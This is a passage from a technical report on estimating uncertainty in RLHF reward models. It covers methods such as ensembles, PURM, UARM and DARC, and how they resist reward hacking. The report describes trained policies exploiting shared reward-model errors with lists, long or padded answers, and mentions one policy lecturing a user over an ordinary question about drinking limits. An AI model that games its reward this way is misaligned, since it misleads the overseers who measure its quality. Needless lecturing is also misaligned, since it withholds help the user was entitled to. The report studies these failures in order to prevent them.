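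The next table lists the settings in *RewardUQ* and what each method needs to score one response.

| Method | What varies | Setting | Computation per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small heads | Networks with two layers of 128 units | 20 heads | One pass, then 20 small heads |
| LoRA adapters | Corrections inside the network | 8 adapters | Eight passes |
| Dropout | Units switched off just before the output layer | 20 random patterns | One pass, 20 output calculations, one reference model pass |
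| Bayesian linear head | Weights of the output layer | One head | One pass and one matrix calculation |

The dropout method needs a reference model because it gets its rewards from a policy trained with DPO. The reward is the log of the ratio of that policy's probability for a response to the reference model's.

### Rewards must be centred first

Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's constant undetermined, which causes trouble as soon as there are several models. Suppose three members give the friendly and terse Everest answers these scores:

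| Member | Friendly | Terse | Probability of choosing friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 0.73 |
| 3 | −3 | −4 | 0.73 |

The members agree completely about the choice, but the scores for the friendly answer have a standard deviation of 5. All of that apparent uncertainty comes from constants that change no preference. The constants also distort the ensemble's median and minimum, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out. They add a small penalty to the loss,

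$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2,$$

which is lowest when the two rewards sum to zero. Each member's scores then move toward 0.5 and −0.5, and the false spread disappears. Models trained on ratings don't need this penalty, because ratings fix the scale. *RewardUQ* includes the same penalty for its two ensembles and warns that developers often overlook it.

The Bayesian head has a similar problem. Suppose the second feature in the earlier example describes the topic, so it equals 1 for both Everest answers. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt never test this feature. If the answers have features (1, 1) and (0, 1), each score has an uncertainty of about 1, but the difference between the scores has an uncertainty of only 0.1 because the topic cancels out. A developer who only needs to compare responses can avoid both problems by measuring the uncertainty of the difference directly.

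### From rewards to confidence bounds

*RewardUQ* turns each estimate into an interval, $r \pm b\,u$, where $b$ is a multiplier that sets its width. Suppose one response has a reward of 1.2 ± 0.3 and another 0.4 ± 0.6. The predicted probability of preferring the first is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. The upper bound combines the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second, and the lower bound does the reverse:

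$$\sigma(1.5-(-0.2)) = \sigma(1.7) = 0.846, \qquad \sigma(0.9-1.0)=\sigma(-0.1)=0.475.$$

The intervals overlap between 0.9 and 1.0, so the lower bound falls below one half, and the choice counts as unconfident.

These bounds are cautious because they assume both rewards are off by the full margin in opposite directions. If the two errors were independent, the margins would combine to $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.6^2} = 0.67$. The probability would then lie between 0.53 and 0.81, and the same choice would count as confident.

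Bounds also help interpret the probability of 0.73 discussed at the start of the report. Rewards of 2 and 1, each with a margin of 0.1, give bounds of 0.69 and 0.77, which suggests that people's choices are really split and that the model has estimated the split well. With margins of 1, the bounds are 0.27 and 0.95, and the 0.73 is little more than a guess. This interpretation follows *RewardUQ* in assuming that each response has one fixed reward and that only the choice is random. A variance head like the one in URM instead treats the reward itself as random.

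### Four methods compared in RewardUQ

Most earlier studies picked a single method and tested whether it improved an application. *RewardUQ*, published by a team at ETH Zurich in February 2026, compares all four methods in the table on the quality of their uncertainty estimates. The team used the methods to train reward models on three sets of preference pairs: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). They started from either general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. For LoRA and dropout, they stopped at 4 billion parameters to limit compute. They tested all the reward models on RewardBench.

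The evaluation splits correct and incorrect predictions into confident ones, whose intervals don't overlap, and unconfident ones. A good method makes many confident correct predictions and few confident errors.

Expected calibration error measures the calibration of the predicted probabilities, and a new measure does the same for the bounds. The new measure sorts pairs of responses into bins by the upper bound on the probability that people prefer one response, and it counts an error only when people chose that response more often than the bound allows. If the upper bounds in a bin average 0.70 and people chose the response 75% of the time, the bin contributes an error of 0.05, weighted by its size. If people chose it 60% of the time, the bin contributes nothing. Lower bounds give the same result, because a lower bound for one response implies an upper bound for the other. Since only violations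 count, very wide bounds score perfectly, so the measure is informative only alongside the number of confident predictions.

The ranking score combines accuracy and confidence. With $A$ for accuracy, and $T$ and $F$ for the shares of all pairs with a confident correct and a confident incorrect prediction, it is

$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{T}{A+\alpha(1-A)} - \frac{F}{(1-A)+\alpha A}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the score depends only on how often the method is confident when right and when wrong, not on its accuracy. At $\alpha = 1$, the score is $T - F$. The team chose $\alpha = 0.2$.

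Suppose a model is 80% accurate, and is confident in half of its correct predictions and a fifth of its errors. Then $T = 0.40$, $F = 0.04$ and the score is $0.40/0.84 - 0.04/0.36 = 0.37$. But an equally accurate model that is always confident scores $0.80/0.84 - 0.20/0.36 = 0.40$. A model with no uncertainty estimate can therefore rank higher than one that separates its good and bad predictions fairly well. When choosing training settings, the team preselected those with a calibration error of at most 0.05 and a bound error of at most 0.01, but a well-calibrated model with zero-width intervals could still pass.

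The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. With general Qwen3 models, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the features during training. Most earlier studies started from general language models, and the team concludes that many would have done better with a model already tuned for reward.

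Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes to overconfidence. Confident correct predictions increased faster than confident errors fell. Calibration was similar across methods, with errors usually below 0.10 for the probabilities and 0.04 for the bounds. There were exceptions. For example, the small-head ensemble's bound error rose sharply on the general 32-billion-parameter model.

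The Skywork models' advantage is useful in practice, but it may come mainly from better reward predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. These models had already learned from about 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains. A Bayesian head added to a Skywork model measures only how well the new pairs determine the last layer, not how uncertain the features are.

The team chose not to train policies with these estimates because the randomness of policy training would make the estimates harder to compare. It therefore isn't known whether the methods would rank the same way on responses from a policy optimised to score highly.

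### Does the spread follow the error?

RewardBench shows whether a prediction was right, but not how far its probability was from the true one. In 2022, Gleave and Irving measured this gap by training one reward model, the oracle, on a full dataset of human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They then drew artificial labels from the oracle's probabilities and trained ensembles on part of that data. Since the oracle's probabilities were the true ones by construction, they could calculate each ensemble's error on every comparison.

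The ensemble's spread correlated only weakly with that error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for 13% of the variance. Training members on different random halves of the data made no significant difference. In a separate experiment with the original human labels, the researchers repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the labels only for the one on which the ensemble disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

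Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it keeps each member close to that model, which also limits how much the members can differ. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one.

However, a correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence of poor uncertainty estimates than it seems. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution and half of the comparisons have typical errors twice as large as the rest. Even a method that knew the typical size of every error would then achieve a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the actual errors, because very uncertain predictions sometimes turn out right. The result is poor only if the true uncertainty varied by much more than a factor of two. The failure to choose better comparisons than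 random selection also suggests that the estimates are poor, but Gleave and Irving acknowledge that random selection may be hard to beat on a narrow task such as summarisation.

Their explanation seems to conflict with the advice in *RewardUQ* to start from one well-tuned reward model, but the two studies measure different things. A better starting model raises accuracy, which raises the ranking score. However, every configuration in *RewardUQ* builds its members on a single starting model, so the comparison doesn't test what separately pretrained members would add.

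### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein's team at Google pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. Versions of the same size differed only in their random seeds. The team then fine-tuned each version five times per task, which produced 25 reward models per task at each size. These models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

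The response that one reward model scored highest also tended to score highly under models from the same pretraining run, but it scored significantly lower under models from other runs. Ensemble members that share a pretrained model therefore share some of its errors, and their agreement makes a response's score look more reliable than it is.

Separate pretraining reduced this problem without removing it. When the team trained policies on the average reward of five separately pretrained models, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Every member favoured these changes, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close comparisons but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may make the same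 wrong extrapolation. They expect test-time dropout to have this weakness too. The Bayesian head's uncertainty estimate does grow with distance from the training comparisons, but only if the unfamiliar response also has unfamiliar features.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the mathematics. Let each member's error be a part $s$ that all members share plus an independent part $v_k$ of its own, both averaging zero. Then

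$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(s) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u^2] = \mathrm{Var}(v).$$

Averaging reduces only the members' own errors, and the spread measures only those errors. Suppose the shared error and each member's own error both have variance 1. The average then has an error variance of 1.2 with five members and 1.01 with a hundred, while the expected squared spread is 1 in both cases. Without the shared error, the average of a hundred members would have an error variance of 0.01, and the expected squared spread would still be 1. Members can therefore disagree widely even when their average is accurate, or agree closely when it is badly wrong.

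No calculation on the members' scores can reveal the error they all share. Suppose all five members give the friendly Everest answer a centred score of 2. From these scores alone, a developer can't tell whether the answer's true quality is 2, or is 0 and every member overrates it by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as human judgments or an automatic check.

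They also calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is equivalent to. If the errors of $K$ judges have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, the ensemble is equivalent to $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent judges. In their audit, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this number above $1/0.56 \approx 1.8$.

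The figure of 1.5 is rough and may be too low. The audit measured errors against another learned judge, and Afrin and Shihab show that noise in that judge looks exactly like an error shared by all members. The choice of judge also matters a lot, since two candidate judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. In addition, the audit used only small language models to write the responses.

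Shared errors have several sources. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, even when the preference data were the same, so members built on the same one would all inherit its bias. Errors can also come from the labels. If most annotators miss the false pasta claim, every member learns to score such answers highly, and more labels from the same annotators only make the members agree more. Using different models as judges doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against a panel of models learned patterns of reasoning that most of the panel endorsed even though the answers were wrong.

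### Calibration on unfamiliar responses

Good calibration on test data does not rule out these failures, because calibration only requires that the errors in each group of predictions cancel out. Gleave and Irving's ensembles had well-calibrated average predictions, but the spread of predictions within each ensemble was a poor indicator of individual errors.

Suppose a test set contains 990 familiar pairs and 10 unfamiliar ones, and a reward model always gives its preferred response a probability of 0.80. It is right on 80% of the familiar pairs and half of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is 79.7%, so its calibration error is only 0.3 percentage points across the whole test set, but 30 points on the unfamiliar pairs.

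If unfamiliar responses get high rewards, policy training makes them more common, until they may make up most of what the reward model has to score. Eisenstein and colleagues observed the start of this process when the ensemble members' rankings of the policy's responses became less correlated during training, especially between models from different pretraining runs. But the spread of lists and long summaries shows that a policy can also move to responses that the members agree on but score wrongly. To find those errors, a developer has to collect new human judgments on the policy's responses during training and calculate the calibration error on them separately.

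## Using uncertainty in optimisation and data collection

An uncertainty estimate is useful if it changes which responses a policy learns from or which comparisons people label. Suppose three members of an ensemble score two responses, X and Y, to the same prompt.

| Response | Member scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 5, −1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 2.2 |
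| Y | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mean and the median pick X. The minimum and the penalised mean pick Y, because the third member gives X a low score.

Y is the better choice if X contains a false claim that only the third member detects, but if that member is wrong, a cautious rule rejects the better response. Best-of-n and PPO make caution more likely to be the right choice, because the harder they search for high scores, the more the winning scores tend to overstate quality.

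### Cautious rules tested against a gold reward model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty using Gao's gold reward set-up. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, and the team trained proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the labels. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

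The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, selecting responses by the ensemble's mean score still led to reward hacking, but using the minimum score or a variance penalty prevented it at every sample size tested.

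Reward hacking was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. A variance penalty leaves the policy more room to improve than a KL penalty does, because it discourages only movement toward responses on which the ensemble members disagree, while a KL penalty discourages all movement away from the starting model, including improvements.

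The variance between ensemble members' scores supports this explanation. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean score, but only by about 20% when the objective also penalised variance. The policy trained on the mean had therefore moved toward responses that some members overrated. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member added little. The benefit persisted with larger proxy reward models and more data, so ensembles did more than compensate for a weak reward model.

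Random label flips are a favourable test for ensembles, though, because they don't systematically favour any type of response. Members trained with different random seeds can therefore make different errors. Oversights that most annotators share, such as missing the false pasta claim, lead to the same errors in every member.

### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues ran a harder test with human preferences, comparing ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run. They judged the results with a larger T5 reward model and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data. The next table shows how often the T5 model scored the best-of-n summary above one from the starting model.

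| Source of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five members with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five separately pretrained members | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. The rule for combining scores mattered much less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse than the alternatives overall, though cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models on summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance is a bigger problem there. This may also explain why cautious rules helped more in the gold reward experiments, where most results came from small proxies and a quarter of the labels were wrong.

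PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-n did. In some runs, the T5 judge's score fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models, and in many cases with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining. In ensembles with separately pretrained members, it happened only when the members were the smallest models. However, PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge, which probably shared some of the reward models' errors because it had learned from the same preferences.

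Ensembles could not eliminate reward hacking because their members overrated some of the same responses. These included the lists and long summaries described in the previous section, on which a cautious rule has little disagreement to penalise. After training, summaries also contained about twice as much text copied from the source.

In another task, the reward measured whether the source supported a summary. All the ensemble members favoured short summaries with few numbers, presumably because they make fewer claims that could be wrong. Ensembles helped only a little on this task, and pretraining the members separately made little difference.

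The two studies also measured PPO differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score throughout a run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of the KL penalty, roughly until it stopped improving. They point out that a policy partway through training may not yet have the highest reward it could reach at its distance from the starting model.

### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

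A full ensemble keeps several reward models in memory and scores each response with all of them. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead put three linear output heads on one shared network of 1.3 billion parameters. Policies trained against this version with PPO scored about as high under a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model as policies trained against three complete reward models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than linear heads.

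Weight averaging reduces the cost of scoring further. Alexandre Ramé, who also led the work on rewarded soups, proposed it for reward models in 2024 under the name WARM (weight averaged reward models). The developer fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained network and averages their parameters into one model. If the members' parameters $\theta_k$ stay close together, the averaged model's score is roughly the average of their scores:

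$$r_{\bar\theta}(x,y) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{\theta_k}(x,y), \qquad \bar\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k.$$

The developer still has to train every member, but scoring a response then takes one pass. *UMM-RM* describes parameter averaging as a way to make rewards more reliable on responses unlike the training data.

Averaging the weights achieves this saving but loses the uncertainty estimate. Under this approximation, the averaged model gives X a score of about 3 and Y a score of 2.5, but doesn't show that the members disagreed about X. It therefore can't be used to take the minimum across members or apply a variance penalty. The approximation also holds only if the members share a starting point, so they inherit the same pretraining errors. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight averaging and LoRA ensembles has covered only members that share their pretraining.

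### PURM: a penalty for overlapping rewards

A single reward model can also supply an uncertainty penalty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train a network called PURM on ordinary comparisons to predict a normal distribution for each response, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability of preferring one response to another averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the difference $z$ between the two rewards:

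$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_1-\mu_2,\; s_1^2+s_2^2).$$

As with PRISM's experts, training widens the distributions on pairs where the model's prediction is wrong and narrows them where it is right.

A standard deviation of 10 is large if other rewards lie 1 point away and tiny if they lie 10,000 points away. PURM therefore measures uncertainty by how much two distributions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

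$$\mathrm{BC} = \sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right).$$

The overlap equals 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. A response's uncertainty $u$ is its average overlap with many other responses. During PPO, those other responses are up to 10,000 of the most recent samples, and the policy receives the reward $\mu - \lambda u$ with $\lambda = 10$.

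The team trained PURM on half of the preference data and a separate judge on the other half. With the scalar reward, the judge's score began to fall after about 1,500 PPO steps. An ensemble of five scalar models delayed the decline slightly, while PURM delayed it to about step 3,000 and reached the highest score. Without the penalty, PURM was only slightly better than the scalar model, and with $\lambda = 100$ the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. In one example, a user asked how much alcohol they could drink per day. The policy trained on the scalar reward lectured the user for asking an inappropriate question, while the PURM policy discussed health and recommended limits.

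These results suggest that the penalty helped, but there are reasons to doubt that it works by measuring the reward model's ignorance. Suppose every distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and most responses have a mean of 0. A typical response then has an overlap of about 1 and a penalised reward of about −10, while a response with a mean of 6 has an overlap of only 0.01 and a penalised reward of 5.9. The penalty increases the gap between them from 6 points to nearly 16, so a response that the reward model greatly overrates gains relative to others. The recent samples also come from different prompts, and Bradley-Terry rewards are not comparable across prompts.

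The code printed in the paper also differs from the formula. It averages $\log\sigma(z)$ over 1,000 samples of $z$, instead of averaging $\sigma(z)$ and then taking the logarithm. Suppose the model wrongly scores the chosen response 1 point below the rejected one. Raising the standard deviation of $z$ from 0 to 2 lowers the loss from 1.3 to 1.1 under the formula, but raises it from 1.3 to 1.6 in the code. Because $\log\sigma$ is concave, more spread around the same mean always raises the code's loss, as it does with URM's squared error on samples.

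If the experiments used this code, the overlap mostly reflected how close together the means were. The reported overlap of 0.031 on familiar chat prompts is consistent with very narrow distributions. If the means were normally distributed and the distributions were equally wide, the means would have spread about 45 times as widely as each distribution.

Sun and colleagues tested the estimate by flipping a growing share of the training labels. Uncertainty peaked when about half were flipped and then fell, as it should. But with half the labels flipped, the comparisons contain no information, so the means move together and the overlap rises even if the standard deviations don't change. Uncertainty was also 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat data. This shows that the measure responds to unfamiliar material, but not that it identifies the responses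 a policy will exploit. The judge in the PPO experiment learned from the same kind of preference data as PURM. In the same situation, Eisenstein's T5 judge missed some of the reward hacking.

### UARM: conformal intervals and weighted advantages

GRPO can amplify a single inaccurate reward score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a brief, practical tip and the policy writes four responses. A concise, useful answer scores 8, but a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20, which raises the group mean to 9. When GRPO standardises the scores, the padded answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the useful one −0.15, so training makes the useful answer less likely.

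The remedy, UARM (June 2026), starts with a reward model trained with the pinball loss to predict quantiles of the rating. The median serves as the reward. Neighbouring quantiles divide the rating scale into intervals that should each contain equal probability, so the model assigns higher probability density to ratings in narrower intervals.

The predicted quantiles may be wrong, so UARM corrects them with conformal prediction, a general method for setting error margins using data the model has not trained on. For each rated response in this held-out data, UARM tries the narrowest single interval, then the narrowest run of two consecutive intervals, and so on, until the run includes the actual rating. It records the number of intervals needed. If there are 99 held-out responses and the margins should include the actual rating 90% of the time, UARM uses the 90th smallest count. If that count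 is 8, the margin for each new response is its narrowest run of 8 intervals.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If a new response comes from the same source as the 99 held-out ones, its count is equally likely to fall at any rank among the 100, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. In those cases, the margin includes the rating. The guarantee holds even if the quantiles are inaccurate, because poor quantiles lead to wider margins.

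The proof also assumes that longer runs always contain the shorter ones. This assumption can fail when ratings have more than one peak, as they do for the friendly Everest answer, with three 4s and two 1s.

UARM then treats the width of each margin as a sign of noise in the reward. Let $n_i$ be the noise variance of response $i$, $\bar n$ its average over the group, and $\mu$ the group's mean reward. The advantage is

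$$A_i = \frac{v}{v+n_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sqrt v}, \qquad v = \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{Var}(r)-\bar n\big)+\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a small constant. The quantity $v$ estimates how much of the spread in rewards is real, and the first fraction shrinks the advantage of a response with a noisy reward.

In Pan's example, the useful answer still has a negative advantage whatever its weight, because it scores 8 and UARM subtracts the ordinary mean of 9. Its advantage can even become more negative. The rewards have a variance of about 44. Suppose the noise variance is 144 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others. Subtracting the average noise variance of 36.75 leaves $v = 7.25$. The padded answer's advantage drops from 1.66 to 0.20, but the useful answer's goes from −0.15 to −0.33. Giving the padded answer less weight in the mean as well would fix this. With weights of $1/n_i$, the mean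 would be 5.4, which is 2.6 points below the useful answer's score.

The formula also seems to overestimate the noise. The central 90% of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the full width by 1.645, which doubles the estimated standard deviation. If the estimated noise exceeds the variance of the rewards, $v$ falls to $\zeta$ and the policy learns almost nothing from the group.

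Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on ratings of helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm. For each method, they selected the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variance in their ratings the reward model explained.

| Dataset | Random half | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
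| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM came first each time, though its lead over the best alternative was small. The estimates help identify reliable predictions on ordinary test data. The abstract also claims less reward hacking and better policies, but the experiments do not include policy training, which the paper's discussion of limitations leaves for later work. The results also don't show how often the margins contained the true rating.

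### Coverage after the policy changes

The 90% guarantee applies only to responses like those in the calibration data, and policy training changes the responses. Suppose 95% of the calibration responses are plain and 5% are heavily formatted. If the margins include the rating for 94% of the plain responses and 14% of the formatted ones, overall coverage is 90%. If the policy then learns to format half of its answers heavily, coverage falls to 54%, although the reward model and the margins have not changed.

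Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual response as the data grow. The proof assumes that the predicted quantiles become accurate, except on a set of responses that is rare in the calibration data. This stronger result doesn't solve the problem either, because a policy that searches for overrated responses may move into that set.

Some versions of conformal prediction account for changes in the data. One gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data, which helps only if the calibration set contains enough of them. Another widens or narrows the margins depending on whether recent margins contained the true value, which requires new ratings during training. Pan's team plan to add this kind of ongoing calibration.

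### DARC: limiting risk when choosing a response

Cautious rules can also apply to differences between people. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose among several responses from an unchanged language model, so the method needs no further training. Let $R$ be the satisfaction of a randomly chosen person. DARC ranks responses by the entropic value

$$V_\beta = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big],$$

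where a larger $\beta$ means more caution. This gives the same ranking as the exponential reward Dorka used for policy training. It also equals the worst average satisfaction an opponent could achieve by giving unhappy people more weight, if the opponent had to pay for departing from the true population.

Suppose everyone rates one response 7, while half of people rate another 10 and half rate it 5. The divisive response has the higher mean, 7.5. It is still preferred at $\beta = 0.1$, where its entropic value is 7.19, but not at $\beta = 1$, where its entropic value is 5.69. The risk premium is the mean minus the entropic value, here 0.31 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.81 at $\beta = 1$. A developer can limit the premium or subtract an extra multiple of it. Another version of DARC picks the response with the least disagreement among those with nearly the highest entropic value.

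The team evaluated this last version with human ratings, using different people to select responses and to judge them. The final column of the table gives the average rating on the 10% of prompts with the worst outcomes.

| Prompts and selection rule | Mean rating | Standard deviation between raters | Worst prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, highest mean | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All, DARC | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
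| Most divisive fifth, highest mean | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Most divisive fifth, DARC | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The gain grew with disagreement, from 0.13 points on the least divisive fifth of prompts to 1.04 on the most divisive fifth.

The higher mean ratings are surprising because a rule that picks the response with the highest estimated mean should do best on that measure if its estimates are accurate. The estimates were probably noisy, so the rule often chose responses whose scores were too high by chance. Avoiding responses with a wide spread would also avoid many of these mistakes. Part of DARC's benefit may therefore come from handling limited data better rather than from satisfying a wider range of people.

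Most developers don't have several ratings for every candidate response. Zou and colleagues therefore rewrite each candidate a few times and measure how much a reward model's score changes, which adds only 1.5% to 3.2% to response time. This measures the reward model's sensitivity to wording, but it had a rank correlation of 0.65 with disagreement between people, or 0.41 after accounting for length and average reward. They present the measure as a way to find prompts that need attention, not as a calibrated estimate of disagreement.

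### Penalising disagreement and penalising ignorance

DARC's theory distinguishes two reasons for caution, uncertainty about the mean rating and disagreement among raters. With $n$ ratings, the error in the estimated mean is proportional to the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 1 with four ratings and 0.1 with 400, so a penalty for this uncertainty nearly disappears as ratings accumulate. A penalty for disagreement is roughly $\beta/2$ times the variance, so at $\beta = 0.5$ it stays at about 1 point in this example, however many people respond.

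Penalising answers whose reward is uncertain for lack of data is a temporary precaution. If a reward model's scores are uncertain for answers about Everest in an unfamiliar language, the policy can avoid unusual answers until the developer has collected more comparisons. Permanently penalising answers that people disagree about means choosing whose preferences count.

The admissions assistant from the section on distributions shows the effect of that choice. Information about Pell Grants has a value of 10 for 20% of students and −1 for the other 80%, so its average value is 1.2. An answer without it has a value of 0 for everyone. At $\beta = 1$, the information's entropic value is −0.78, so the cautious rule leaves it out. At $\beta = 0.1$, the entropic value is 0.43, so the rule includes it. An entropic penalty strong enough to suppress bad experiences can therefore also suppress something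 that a minority values highly and most people find slightly annoying.

The same rule protects minorities from harm. If 95% of people value a joke at 1 and the remaining 5% value it at −10, its average value is 0.45, but its entropic value at $\beta = 1$ is about −7. The rule protects the people who would be worst off with a response but, like the max-min rule, it does not protect people who lose when something is omitted unless the developer scores that omission as a loss.

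DARC's human evaluation can't reveal this problem because it measures the spread of ratings and the worst prompts, but not whether the same group of people keeps losing out. Zou and colleagues leave user- or group-specific limits to future work. A system that knows which student is asking can include the grant information for those who need it, so it doesn't have to average over students.

UARM and PURM can also confuse disagreement among raters with the reward model's ignorance. A quantile interval can be wide because ratings vary, even if the reward model predicts that variation perfectly. Reducing the advantage of responses with wide intervals would make a policy learn less from divisive answers as well as from unfamiliar ones. An ensemble's spread is a better basis for penalising ignorance, because members trained on enough data can predict the same split in ratings.

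### Choosing which comparisons to label

A cautious rule avoids giving a user response X because the ensemble members disagree about it, but the same disagreement is a reason to ask annotators about X. If annotators prefer X to Y, the third member was probably wrong, and if they prefer Y, the other two probably were. Active learning selects such comparisons to learn more from each label.

A predicted probability near one half isn't enough to make a comparison worth labelling. Suppose four members of an ensemble predict how likely an annotator is to choose the first response in each of two pairs.

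| Pair | Members' predictions | Average | Expected information from one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |

The members agree that people are evenly split on the divisive pair, so another label would teach the ensemble nothing. On the unfamiliar pair, each member makes a confident prediction and half of them must be wrong. The last column comes from

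$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is member $k$'s prediction, $\bar p$ is the average and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew which member was right. A method that selected pairs by the width of a reward distribution could instead spend its budget on divisive pairs.

Selecting many pairs at once creates another problem, because the most informative pairs may be nearly identical. In the earlier example of a Bayesian linear head, three comparisons reduced the uncertainty in a neglected direction from 1 to 0.5. Three more like them would reduce it only to 0.38. A developer therefore needs to update the estimates between batches or vary the prompts. In 2024, Luckeciano Melo and colleagues varied the prompts by adding a term that favours those unlike the ones already selected.

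Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues, also in 2024, studied double Thompson sampling, which concentrates on responses that might be best. It draws a plausible reward model at random and takes the response that model scores highest, then repeats the draw until it gets a different response to compare with the first. In the opening example, members 1 and 2 score X highest and member 3 scores Y highest, so the method would select X and Y for people to compare. It would rarely select two poor responses, even if the members ranked them differently. Both teams report needing fewer labels than with random selection.

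Savings are not guaranteed, as Gleave and Irving found when they failed to beat random selection. The benefit depends on whether the spread of scores tracks real errors and on how varied the available comparisons are.

Active learning also misses errors that all ensemble members share, because it selects responses on which the members disagree. A developer can reserve part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen responses from the current policy. The more the policy exploits a shared error, the more likely these responses are to reveal it. Coste and colleagues collected all their feedback before policy training and left open whether ensembles would help as much when a developer regularly retrains the reward model on new judgments.
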